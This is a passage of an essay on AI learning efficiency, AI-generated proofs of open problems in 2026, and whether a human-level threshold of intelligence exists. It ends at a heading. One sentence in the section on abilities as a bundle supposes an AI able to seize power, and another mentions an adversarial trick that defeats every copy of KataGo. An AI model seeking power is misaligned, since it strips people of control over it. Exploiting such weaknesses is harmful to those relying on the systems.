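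The phrase "almost as much as humans" is based on a small group of people and a single game. Epoch had also said in July that focused training would plausibly help, and developers may since have trained their models on similar games. If that training only taught the models how to play such games, it would be of little use elsewhere, but it may have taught them how to learn from practice. Epoch has observed that more capable models take better notes and gain more from extra playthroughs.

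### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, covers a much wider range of work. Its 134 tasks come from science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. An AI agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a judge that applies hidden tests or marking criteria. *EdgeBench* reports on about 38,000 hours of these runs, mostly with five leading models.

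Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the highest score the model would approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight, so its score rose less with the second doubling of time than with the first.

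The researchers derive the curve from a simple picture of progress. Let x be the share of S_max that a model has reached. The parts it has solved help it with those it hasn't, so progress is proportional to both x and 1 − x. If each step up in difficulty also multiplies the number of possibilities to search, progress depends on the logarithm of time:

dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the curve above.

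A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than a point. The curve is useful for forecasting, but its close fit is weak support for the theory. An average of best-so-far scores can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps in each one. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one.

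A best-so-far score can also rise through luck, since more tries give more chances of a good result. To test this, the researchers let Opus 4.8 work on 17 tasks for 12 continuous hours and compared the results with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best separate attempts 36.1, so the model was using what it had found out earlier.

Teaching a trained system one more skill can still take many tries. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of those versions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

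EdgeBench's best-known finding is that "learning speed", the average number of points a model gains in two hours on 18 of the tasks, doubles about every three months. EdgeBench uses these 18 tasks because models' first scores on them were similar, averaging about 7 points, so differences in what the models already knew should matter less. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the release of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

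This speed is measured per hour, not per sample, so a model could raise it by working faster. The researchers reply that newer models didn't consistently submit more often, and that a larger share of their submissions improved the score. But the submission count leaves out the tests agents run between submissions. Similar first attempts also don't guarantee similar prior knowledge, because some of what a model knows may become useful only later in a task. The trend can't continue for long on this scale, because a model that starts with 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

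All these learning speeds are for AI models. For people, EdgeBench records only experts' total effort on a task, which averaged 57 hours and reached 320, so it doesn't show how quickly their work improved. METR's older *AI R D Evaluation Report* gave people and AI agents equal time on machine-learning research problems. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to judge long-term learning by the first two hours.

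### Learning once for every copy

Patel gives the main economic reply to his own argument. If a person had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer, training them would make no sense. A human life is too short, and the person could then work on only one project at a time. Training a model that learns this inefficiently can still make sense, because every running copy of it gets the skill.

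In an invented example, 300 experts each spend 200 hours teaching a model a skill at $100 an hour, which costs $6 million, and computing brings the total to $10 million. If a short course in the same skill costs $1,000 per person, training the model is cheaper if more than 10,000 people would otherwise have to take the course. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million copies of leading models at once. With 30 million copies, the training would cost about 33 cents per copy.

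Samples can be divided in the same way. If 30 million copies share what was learned from a million practice attempts, that is one attempt for every 30 copies. People can use books and teaching to pass on what they learn, but every student still has to spend time learning it.

This is a good answer to the claim that inefficient training must be uneconomic. It doesn't show that the model learns well from each example, which is the question if intelligence means efficient learning. Copying also spreads weaknesses, so every copy of KataGo with the same weights is vulnerable to the same ring trick.

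### Work that changes faster than training

Copying is worth less when a skill soon goes out of date. If a skill stays useful for L months, and developers need R months to collect the data, train the model and release it, the skill is useful to the copies for only L − R months. If tax rules change once a year and an update takes two months, the model is current for ten months out of twelve. If a firm changes its internal software every month, a two-month update always arrives too late. The firm may also have only forty people who use the software, which is too few to share the cost, and it may not want to give its records to an AI company.

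Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in seven weeks. This doesn't mean that Google can teach a model a new skill in two weeks, because a company can prepare several models at the same time. Neon also scored only one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

Patel uses software engineering as his example of a job with too many unfamiliar problems to train for in advance. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Winning the bet wouldn't prove that models can't learn the job, since he expects much of that demand to come from AI making engineers more useful.

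Some work requires a model to learn on the job or from the kind of lessons people use. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) tested learning from lessons, using 72 chess videos on 12 openings. The system writes questions about each video and keeps those that the video answers but the model can't answer unaided. It then writes a textbook and revises the chapters that leave questions unanswered, keeping a revision only if it helps the model answer more of them correctly. The model's weights never change; to answer a new question, it reads the textbook's table of contents and chooses the relevant chapters.

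When the model played against a copy of itself without the textbook, it came out of the opening in a stronger position 69% of the time. Its answers also kept improving as it worked through more videos. This is much closer to taking a short course than to hiring hundreds of experts. But chess openings are an old subject that the model had probably read about in pretraining, and the 69% figure covers only the opening, not the rest of the game.

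Such a textbook can be copied as easily as weights, without waiting for a training run. If one agent writes good notes on a firm's new software, thousands of others can read them a minute later. Better note-taking, which EBR-bench has begun to detect, therefore does more than cheaper training would to answer the objection about fast-changing work. But notes help only if the model wrote down what mattered and can find it again. In the EdgeBench experiments, Opus 4.8 could keep files and notes whatever the size of its context window, but it still scored four to six points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000.

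## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest test of whether a system trained on huge amounts of data can produce something the data didn't contain, because nobody can write a tutorial or worked examples for a problem that has no known solution. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 of them. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 connected with the prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of code, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

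### Proof as reasoning from first principles

The sum of two even numbers is always even. Trying a million pairs wouldn't prove this, but the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) does, because it covers every pair. It uses only the definition of an even number and the rules of arithmetic. Once mathematicians have fixed their axioms and definitions, they can prove theorems without further observations, which they would need to discover the laws of physics.

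The axioms behind nearly all of modern mathematics fit on a page, yet it took 167 years to get from them to the Riemann hypothesis. "Logical omniscience" is philosophers' term for the unrealistic assumption that anyone who accepts some axioms also knows everything that follows from them. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time and memory a computation needs matter to this problem and to the nature of mathematical knowledge.

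A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The AI companies mostly use one called Lean, which is stricter than a human reader. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), in Computational Complexity, shows this with a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One step of the proof requires nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. If k is 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. People writing the proof on paper ignore such short inputs, but Lean won't accept it until someone deals with them separately.

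Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release, the formal statement didn't match the theorem in the paper. People still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

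Finding a proof takes experience, though checking one does not, because at every point there are countless valid steps and the axioms don't show which ones lead to a proof. Language models learned to pick promising steps first from the mathematics in their pretraining text, and then from practice on problems with answers that a program could check. Mathematicians learn to do this by reading proofs and attempting their own.

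### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In computer science, 3-SAT is a puzzle that can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The puzzle is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling are versions of 3-SAT.

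The rule "A on, or B on, or C off" excludes only the one in eight settings with A off, B off and C on. You can always try every setting, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods exist, and in August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ steps for n switches, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks it. Each extra switch still multiplies the work by about 1.307, but 100 switches take roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

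In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that some exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is a number c greater than 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. (The fastest known method corresponds to a c of 0.386.) Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

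OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is 2 to the power of

constant × n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction after n takes the place of c. With base-2 logarithms, the fraction is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. It keeps shrinking toward zero, so for any positive c, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which makes the hypothesis false.

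The algorithm counts the solutions instead of looking for one. If 1 stands for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, the expression 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)C is 1 when the rule about A, B and C holds and 0 when it doesn't. The product of the expressions for all the rules is 1 only for a setting that satisfies every rule, so adding up the products for all the settings gives the number of solutions. This sum has 2ⁿ terms, but algebra can shorten such sums, just as rewriting ac + ad + bc + bd as (a + b)(c + d) reduces four multiplications to one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a second refutation, also counts solutions. Its references include work on tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers used to organise such sums, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. These references suggest that the new idea is a much better way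 to shorten the sum.

The result has no practical use. Even if the constant in the formula were 1, the new method wouldn't overtake the old record until n reached about 2⁵⁶⁰. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). No computer could store such a puzzle. The result matters because it disproves an assumption researchers had relied on for 27 years.

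Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help check the proof. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI didn't pay them and that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. The group produced a clearer version before the release.

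### An operator with no invariant subspace

If you spin a globe, every point moves except those on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation because the rotation takes each point on the axis to a point on the axis. The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether transformations of a space with infinitely many dimensions must always have a subspace like this.

The points of a Hilbert space are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, so every list has a length, and any two have an angle between them. An operator is a linear rule that turns each list into another without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. A closed subspace is a collection of lists that contains all the sums, multiples and limits of its members. It is nontrivial if it is neither the whole space nor just the list of zeros. The question is whether every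 operator has a nontrivial closed subspace that it maps into itself.

The answer is yes when the space has a finite number of complex dimensions, two or more. The operator always maps at least one line into itself, because finding such a line comes down to solving a polynomial equation, and these equations always have complex solutions. This argument fails in infinite dimensions. For example, the shift, which turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …), maps no line into itself, though it has larger invariant subspaces, such as the set of all lists that begin with 0.

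Applying an operator T repeatedly to any nonzero list x gives x, Tx, T²x and so on. The linear combinations of these lists, together with their limits, form a closed invariant subspace. For a counterexample, this subspace must therefore be the whole space for every nonzero x. With the shift, it is the whole space when x is (1, 0, 0, …), but when x is (0, 1, 0, …) it contains only lists whose first entry is zero.

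In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no closed invariant subspace except zero and the whole space, but they did so in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. The question for Hilbert spaces stayed open until 2 December 2026, when Anthropic released a counterexample that one of its Claude models had found. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes it as a stack of small shifting blocks. A plain shift fails because it only moves numbers to the right, so the links between the blocks must also carry something back. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of how these coupled blocks work.

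Anthropic's paper has five pages, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, and the Lean version has 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits machine-checked proofs, rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the easier case of Banach spaces. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as expected. The statement is false without that word because sums and multiples of x, Tx, T²x and so on can never fill the space without their limits.

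### How the models reached these results

According to Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens as it worked. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a person would need 7,000 hours to get through that much text, or three and a half years of full-time work. The comparison is loose because people don't think only in words, but mathematicians do spend years on hard problems. So although the model needed far more text than a person does to become a mathematician, it may not have needed far more thinking to solve this problem.

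The 14 million tokens don't include training, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention any failed runs. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release, so OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700.

For the invariant subspace problem, the audit credits the discovery to the model and says that Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. It does not give the amount of computation used or the number of attempts.

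Both models built on a great deal of human mathematics. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, and anyone looking for an operator without invariant subspaces could learn from Enflo's and Read's examples.

### From original results to original reasoning

These results support a short argument:

1. Before October 2026 there was no solved example of either problem to learn from.
2. A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist, so the models must have worked these out.
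3. Models like these learn from far more data than any mathematician reads.
4. Inefficient training is therefore compatible with original reasoning.

The argument shows only that needing so much data doesn't mean a system can do nothing except repeat it. The models still learn less efficiently than people do. A mathematician may read a few thousand papers in a career, and some people have done original work after reading far fewer.

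Step 1 needs checking in each case, because AI companies have been wrong about it. Novaknown reports that 14 of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in earlier papers. Those problems were obscure enough for people to overlook an answer. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much less likely to have gone unnoticed, because it would have overturned a large body of work.

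For these two problems, the existing literature also favored the wrong answer. Researchers had built on the hypothesis for decades, so a model that repeated its training data would have treated it as true. In 2023, both Enflo and Charles Neville posted papers claiming that every operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, and Claude's counterexample contradicts them. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes only about n² steps for large n, but OpenAI's system proved in November that the exponent is 9/4.

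### Were the ideas new?

A critic can accept that the results are new and still argue that the models only recombined known methods. Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis in the same month, which is some evidence for this because it suggests that the necessary methods were already available. But people make simultaneous discoveries too, and this isn't taken as evidence that they weren't reasoning. For example, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved the same theorem about computer memory in 1987.

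Recombining known techniques is also hard. If a field has a thousand of them, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four, and almost all are useless. For 3-SAT, applying the standard techniques more thoroughly wasn't enough. Vyas and Williams observed in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2020) that all the known approaches (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method) gave only exponential running times.

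At least one of the October proofs seems to contain something new. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. Her husband, Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the proof unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work, but also said that it uses a completely new code, a way of encoding information.

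Most human mathematics would fail a test that gave no credit for combining known ideas. Gasarch makes this point ironically in the Computational Complexity post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), saying that AI only combines known ideas and writes them up badly, while most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. Einstein, for example, took the geometry of general relativity from mathematicians who had developed it for other reasons.

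Solving P versus NP would be a more demanding test. The problem asks, roughly, whether every puzzle with solutions that are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers have proved that a wide class of techniques can't settle it, so a solution will need something outside that class. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it requires new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". He could be right, though he admits in the same post that in 2022 he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all. No human has solved P versus NP either, so failing to solve it can't show a lack of original reasoning unless every mathematician lacks it too. Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), complains about critics who choose a harder test each time AI passes the last one.

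### Did the models just try often enough?

OpenAI's system failed on more than nine in ten problems, and nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts the successes took. Neither fact is a serious objection, because a proof is valid no matter how many failures came before it, and a long one is almost impossible to find by luck. They would matter if the questions had called for a yes or no, since a system that guessed on 3,700 of them would be right about half the time.

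Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each, only one of which works. A system that chose at random would succeed about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If it had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, it would have made only about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. A system that has learned to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and at 90% about once in 200. Search can make up for imperfect judgement, as it does for AlphaGo Zero, but it can't replace it altogether. The number of attempts therefore shows how good a system's judgement is and affects the cost, but a large number doesn't mean that the system wasn't reasoning.

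Mathematicians also search for solutions, and in decades of work on invariant subspaces, nearly everything they tried failed and went unpublished. Hardly any mathematician would have a success rate as high as one in ten on famous open problems. This comparison slightly favors the AI, because OpenAI's list may have included many problems that few people had seriously tried.

### Does it only work where answers can be checked?

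This objection is the most convincing of the three. Fortnow recounts in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that a speaker at a mathematics conference in January 2025 showed a slide that read "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques". With a proof checker such as Lean, a model can practise much as AlphaZero did. It can attempt millions of theorems, have Lean check every attempt, and train on the proofs that pass. Much of its skill may come from a kind of practice that few other subjects allow.

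That explains how a model could become so good at mathematics, but doesn't make the model's proofs any less original. The model still has to find the proof, because a checker can reject a wrong one but can't suggest a right one. We don't think any less of Gauss's theorems because others could verify them. People benefit from checking as much as machines do. Enflo is a leading expert on invariant subspaces, yet a machine-checked proof now contradicts a conclusion of his 2023 paper.

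The objection does limit what we can infer about other work. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes how, as a graduate student, he checked every step of a difficult proof but had no answer when his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and which definitions will be useful, and no program can check whether those decisions are right. People chose the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem long before any model worked on them. Few mathematicians have posed questions as good as these, and those who did had no program to check their attempts as they practised.

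## From apes to humans, and AI at work: is there a human-level threshold?

No chimpanzee can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, and before computers only people could prove anything. Writing, farming on purpose and building rockets also began with people. Such abilities suggest a human-level threshold, a level of ability, reached by humans, at which a mind starts to do new kinds of things and not just more of the same.

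People who argue about a human-level threshold often mean different things by it. Some think a mind is either general or not, and that ours are the first general ones. Others see human ability as a short stretch of a much longer scale. Still others doubt there is a single level to reach, because they see human ability as a set of separate abilities that a machine could acquire in any order.

### General or not, with nothing in between

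In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this with other systems that lost their limits through a small change in design. The Romans needed new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any number. His argument runs roughly like this:

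1. A brain with pen and paper can carry out any computation, given enough time.
2. Following an explanation is a kind of computation.
3. A person can therefore understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and paper.
4. So no mind is of a higher kind than ours, and a superintelligent machine would only think faster and remember more.

Step 3 is the weak one, because being able to follow an explanation is different from being able to find it. A program that writes out every possible theory will eventually reach the right one, but it would take far too long to be useful. That program is also a universal explainer if we ignore time. But if time matters, a mind that needs an hour for what would take us a million years is, for practical purposes, as far beyond us as we are beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch would answer that blind search isn't creativity, which he thinks depends on a particular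 program that nobody has discovered yet. He may be right, but then the comparison with computers gives his argument little support, since a laptop is a universal computer without being a universal explainer.

Thane Ruthenis (2023) applies a similar idea to AI in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, writing that a system "is either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between." The essay offers two analogies. The first is that a system either can run any program or it can't, and one that falls just short is far weaker. The second is that a few simple requirements for sound reasoning lead only to the rules of probability, so perhaps there is also only one way to be generally intelligent.

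For Ruthenis, the core of general intelligence is the ability to form new abstractions and work with them. People think of a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy or market by its own rules. Any mind smaller than the world it lives in needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

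A system without the ability can adapt only in ways its training prepared it for. A language model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, though it has surely never seen that name. Ruthenis suggests that the model has ready-made slots for a variable's name and value, and that it does everything else the same way, with slots for more abstract things. Such a model would know nearly every abstraction people have invented but couldn't make a new one.

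The skills behind a general ability to model anything could improve gradually, even if a system either has that ability or lacks it. In that case, nothing dramatic need happen when the skills become sufficient. Ruthenis partly concedes this, saying that the general part of a mind may start out weak, seldom used and often overruled by habit, and that people with modern brains hunted and gathered for many thousands of years before they built cities. The concession makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because a system just above the threshold would behave almost exactly like one just below it.

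The essay also predicted that systems below the threshold would contribute nothing important to research, which is difficult to reconcile with the AI proofs of autumn 2026. If the models that produced those proofs are below the threshold, a mind can do original mathematics without crossing it. If they are above it, they should be on their way to outperforming people at everything, and their record at ordinary work will show whether they are. A defender of the essay could still reply that the models only recombined known ideas.

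### A short stretch of a long scale

Yudkowsky complained in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people picture intelligence as a line running from the village idiot to Einstein. He argued that if the line also included a mouse and a chimpanzee, the two men would be practically in the same place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this picture in *Superintelligence* (2014) to warn that an AI that has taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's very soon afterwards.

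The biological argument is that all healthy people have the same mental machinery, and that even Einstein's differed only in how well it was tuned. A complicated organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes every generation. If an organ needed 20 particular genes and 80% of people had each one, only about 1% of people would have all 20. Evolution can therefore build such an organ only from genes that nearly everyone has.

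Better settings could still make more than a small difference to what someone can do, because the line in the picture has no units and its proportions depend on the measure. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while most adults' brains are within 20% of the average, so a large one is about one and a half times the size of a small one. That is 1.6 doublings from chimpanzee to human and 0.6 within the human range, so the human range is not a negligible part of the line. If the measure is contributions to physics, the average person is level with the chimpanzee and Einstein is very far ahead of both.

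Games don't support the picture very well either. Chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. Progress is faster now, but the human range can still be wide. Stewart reports that in Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards, leading models went in six months from winning almost no games to winning over 90% at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best people win an estimated 85%.

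### A bundle with no single level

Machines already beat people at arithmetic, recall and speed, but lag behind them at other tasks. If each ability keeps improving at its own rate, a machine that has just matched us at the last one will be far ahead at most of the others, so AI will never be at human level in everything at once. Some human talents, such as recognising faces, have little to do with what makes people powerful, and a machine could do without them. It could make up for weakness in others, as Deep Blue probably made up for weaker judgement with search.

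On this view, it is better to ask about consequences one at a time. An AI might be able to speed up AI research, upend the economy or seize power while still being very bad at something every ten-year-old can do. Whether an AI can suffer may have nothing to do with any of these abilities, since pigs can suffer but can't do arithmetic.

The view depends on the abilities being fairly independent, and in people they aren't. Someone with a large vocabulary is usually better than average at puzzles, and a single common factor accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores across a varied set of mental tests. Similarly, an AI model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on the rest, which is why Epoch AI can merge many benchmarks into one index of capability.

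But abilities that are correlated across models can still reach human level at different times. Suppose models improve at coding and graphic design at the same rate, with coding five years ahead. The two abilities would be perfectly correlated, but graphic design would stay five years behind.

Separate abilities can also produce a sudden change in results. If AI does 90% of a job a hundred times as fast as a person, and a person still does the remaining 10%, the whole job gets done only

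1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9

times as fast. When AI can do 99% of the job, the figure is about 50, and when it can do everything, it is 100. An observer who saw only the total might think that the machine had changed in kind at the end, when it had merely learned the last few tasks.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

There is only one known case of a species reaching human ability. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. The others were about dealing with others, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution.

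On the physical tests the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests the children averaged about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. The difference was largest in social learning. In one test an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube. The children generally copied the method, while the apes tended to try their own, such as biting the tube.

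The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children's age also matters. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, again found that two-year-olds did as well as apes on physical tests. By the age of four, the children did better than the apes on those tests too, while the apes' performance had not changed.

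So young children are ahead of apes at learning from other people rather than at reasoning in general, and their other advantages follow from that. This is easier to explain if human intelligence is a collection of abilities than if it is a single general ability, although someone who holds the second view can say that a two-year-old hasn't fully developed that ability yet.

### A larger brain of the usual design

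The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei in a sample of the liquid. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) she reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain scaled up to that size. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

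The genetic change was also small. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and about half of those changes happened in the human lineage. A compressed list of that half would take up roughly 20 megabytes, and most of the changes probably do nothing, so whatever evolution added to our prior since the split can be described briefly.

Both facts fit the idea of a scale, since more of the same seems to have produced results that look entirely new. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. One count found almost twice as many neurons in a pilot whale's neocortex as in ours, yet neither elephants nor pilot whales have built anything.

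### What other people have already learned

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people overrate the individual human mind. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes what happens to clever people who lack local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded in the Australian interior with a companion, John King. They had seen the local Yandruwandha people make cakes from nardoo, a fern, and made their own, but they seem to have skipped some of the steps that make the plant safe. They ate pounds of it a day and wasted away, because raw nardoo destroys vitamin B1. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

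Groups can lose knowledge as well. An epidemic struck the Inughuit of north-west Greenland in the 1820s and killed many of the people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors had the same kind of brains as their parents and good reason to reinvent both tools, but they went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills.

Henrich's best example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can poison someone over years. A cook who experimented by herself would conclude that most of the steps were a waste of time, so she could only get this right in one lifetime by trusting the recipe.

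This makes a person's sample count misleading. If a hundred cooks took two centuries to arrive at a recipe, a girl who learns it by watching for a week benefits from 20,000 years of cooking. Someone who counted only her week would think her an astonishingly efficient learner. Educated adults learned much of what they can do from others in this way. A student can learn calculus in a year because it can be taught, which doesn't show that a human brain could discover it in a year.

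Language models inherit the same culture too. Their training text is full of recipes, proofs and proverbs that other people worked out, and they are trained on far more of it than any student reads. Counting the experience of earlier generations therefore raises the totals for both people and models, so it can't explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to learn from written culture what a person learns from millions.

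### Apes in the family

If culture explains most of the gap between apes and humans, an ape raised among people should close much of it. Several families have tried this. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua matched him in many practical skills, and at first obeyed more spoken requests than he did, but she never learned to speak. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald was imitating her barks. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say about four words after years of coaching.

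Speech was an unfair test, because apes have poor control over their voices. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate by pointing to symbols, at first by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. At eight, he carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd so that he couldn't guess what people wanted. A two-year-old girl carried out 66%. She went on to hold conversations, but Kanzi's own messages remained short and were mostly about things he wanted.

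These apes had teachers, toys and years of human company but still didn't acquire human abilities, so children must bring something to culture that apes lack. This weakens any claim that data alone explains human abilities, but not Henrich's position, since he thinks natural selection shaped people to learn from each other. The evidence doesn't show how large this difference between children and apes is.

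A simple model shows that it could be small. Let K be a group's stock of useful knowledge. The next generation keeps a share r of it, adds a fixed amount a by its own efforts, and adds a further gK by building on what it knows:

next K = (r + g) × K + a

If r + g is less than 1, the stock levels off at a / (1 − r − g). With r at 0.90 and g at 0.05, that is 20 times what one generation could discover alone. If r rises to 0.94, the limit is 100 times. At 0.96, knowledge grows without limit. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012), in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-up of Cumulative Culture*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model.

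The model has a real threshold, but it applies to groups. An individual with r at 0.96 is barely distinguishable from one with r at 0.94. A group just past the threshold also accumulates knowledge very slowly. At 1% growth a generation, knowledge doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,700 years, which could help explain why people with modern brains took so long to build cities. The step from apes to humans is the best evidence for a difference in kind between minds, but in this model a modest improvement in copying produces that step.

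### Eleven jobs at Epoch

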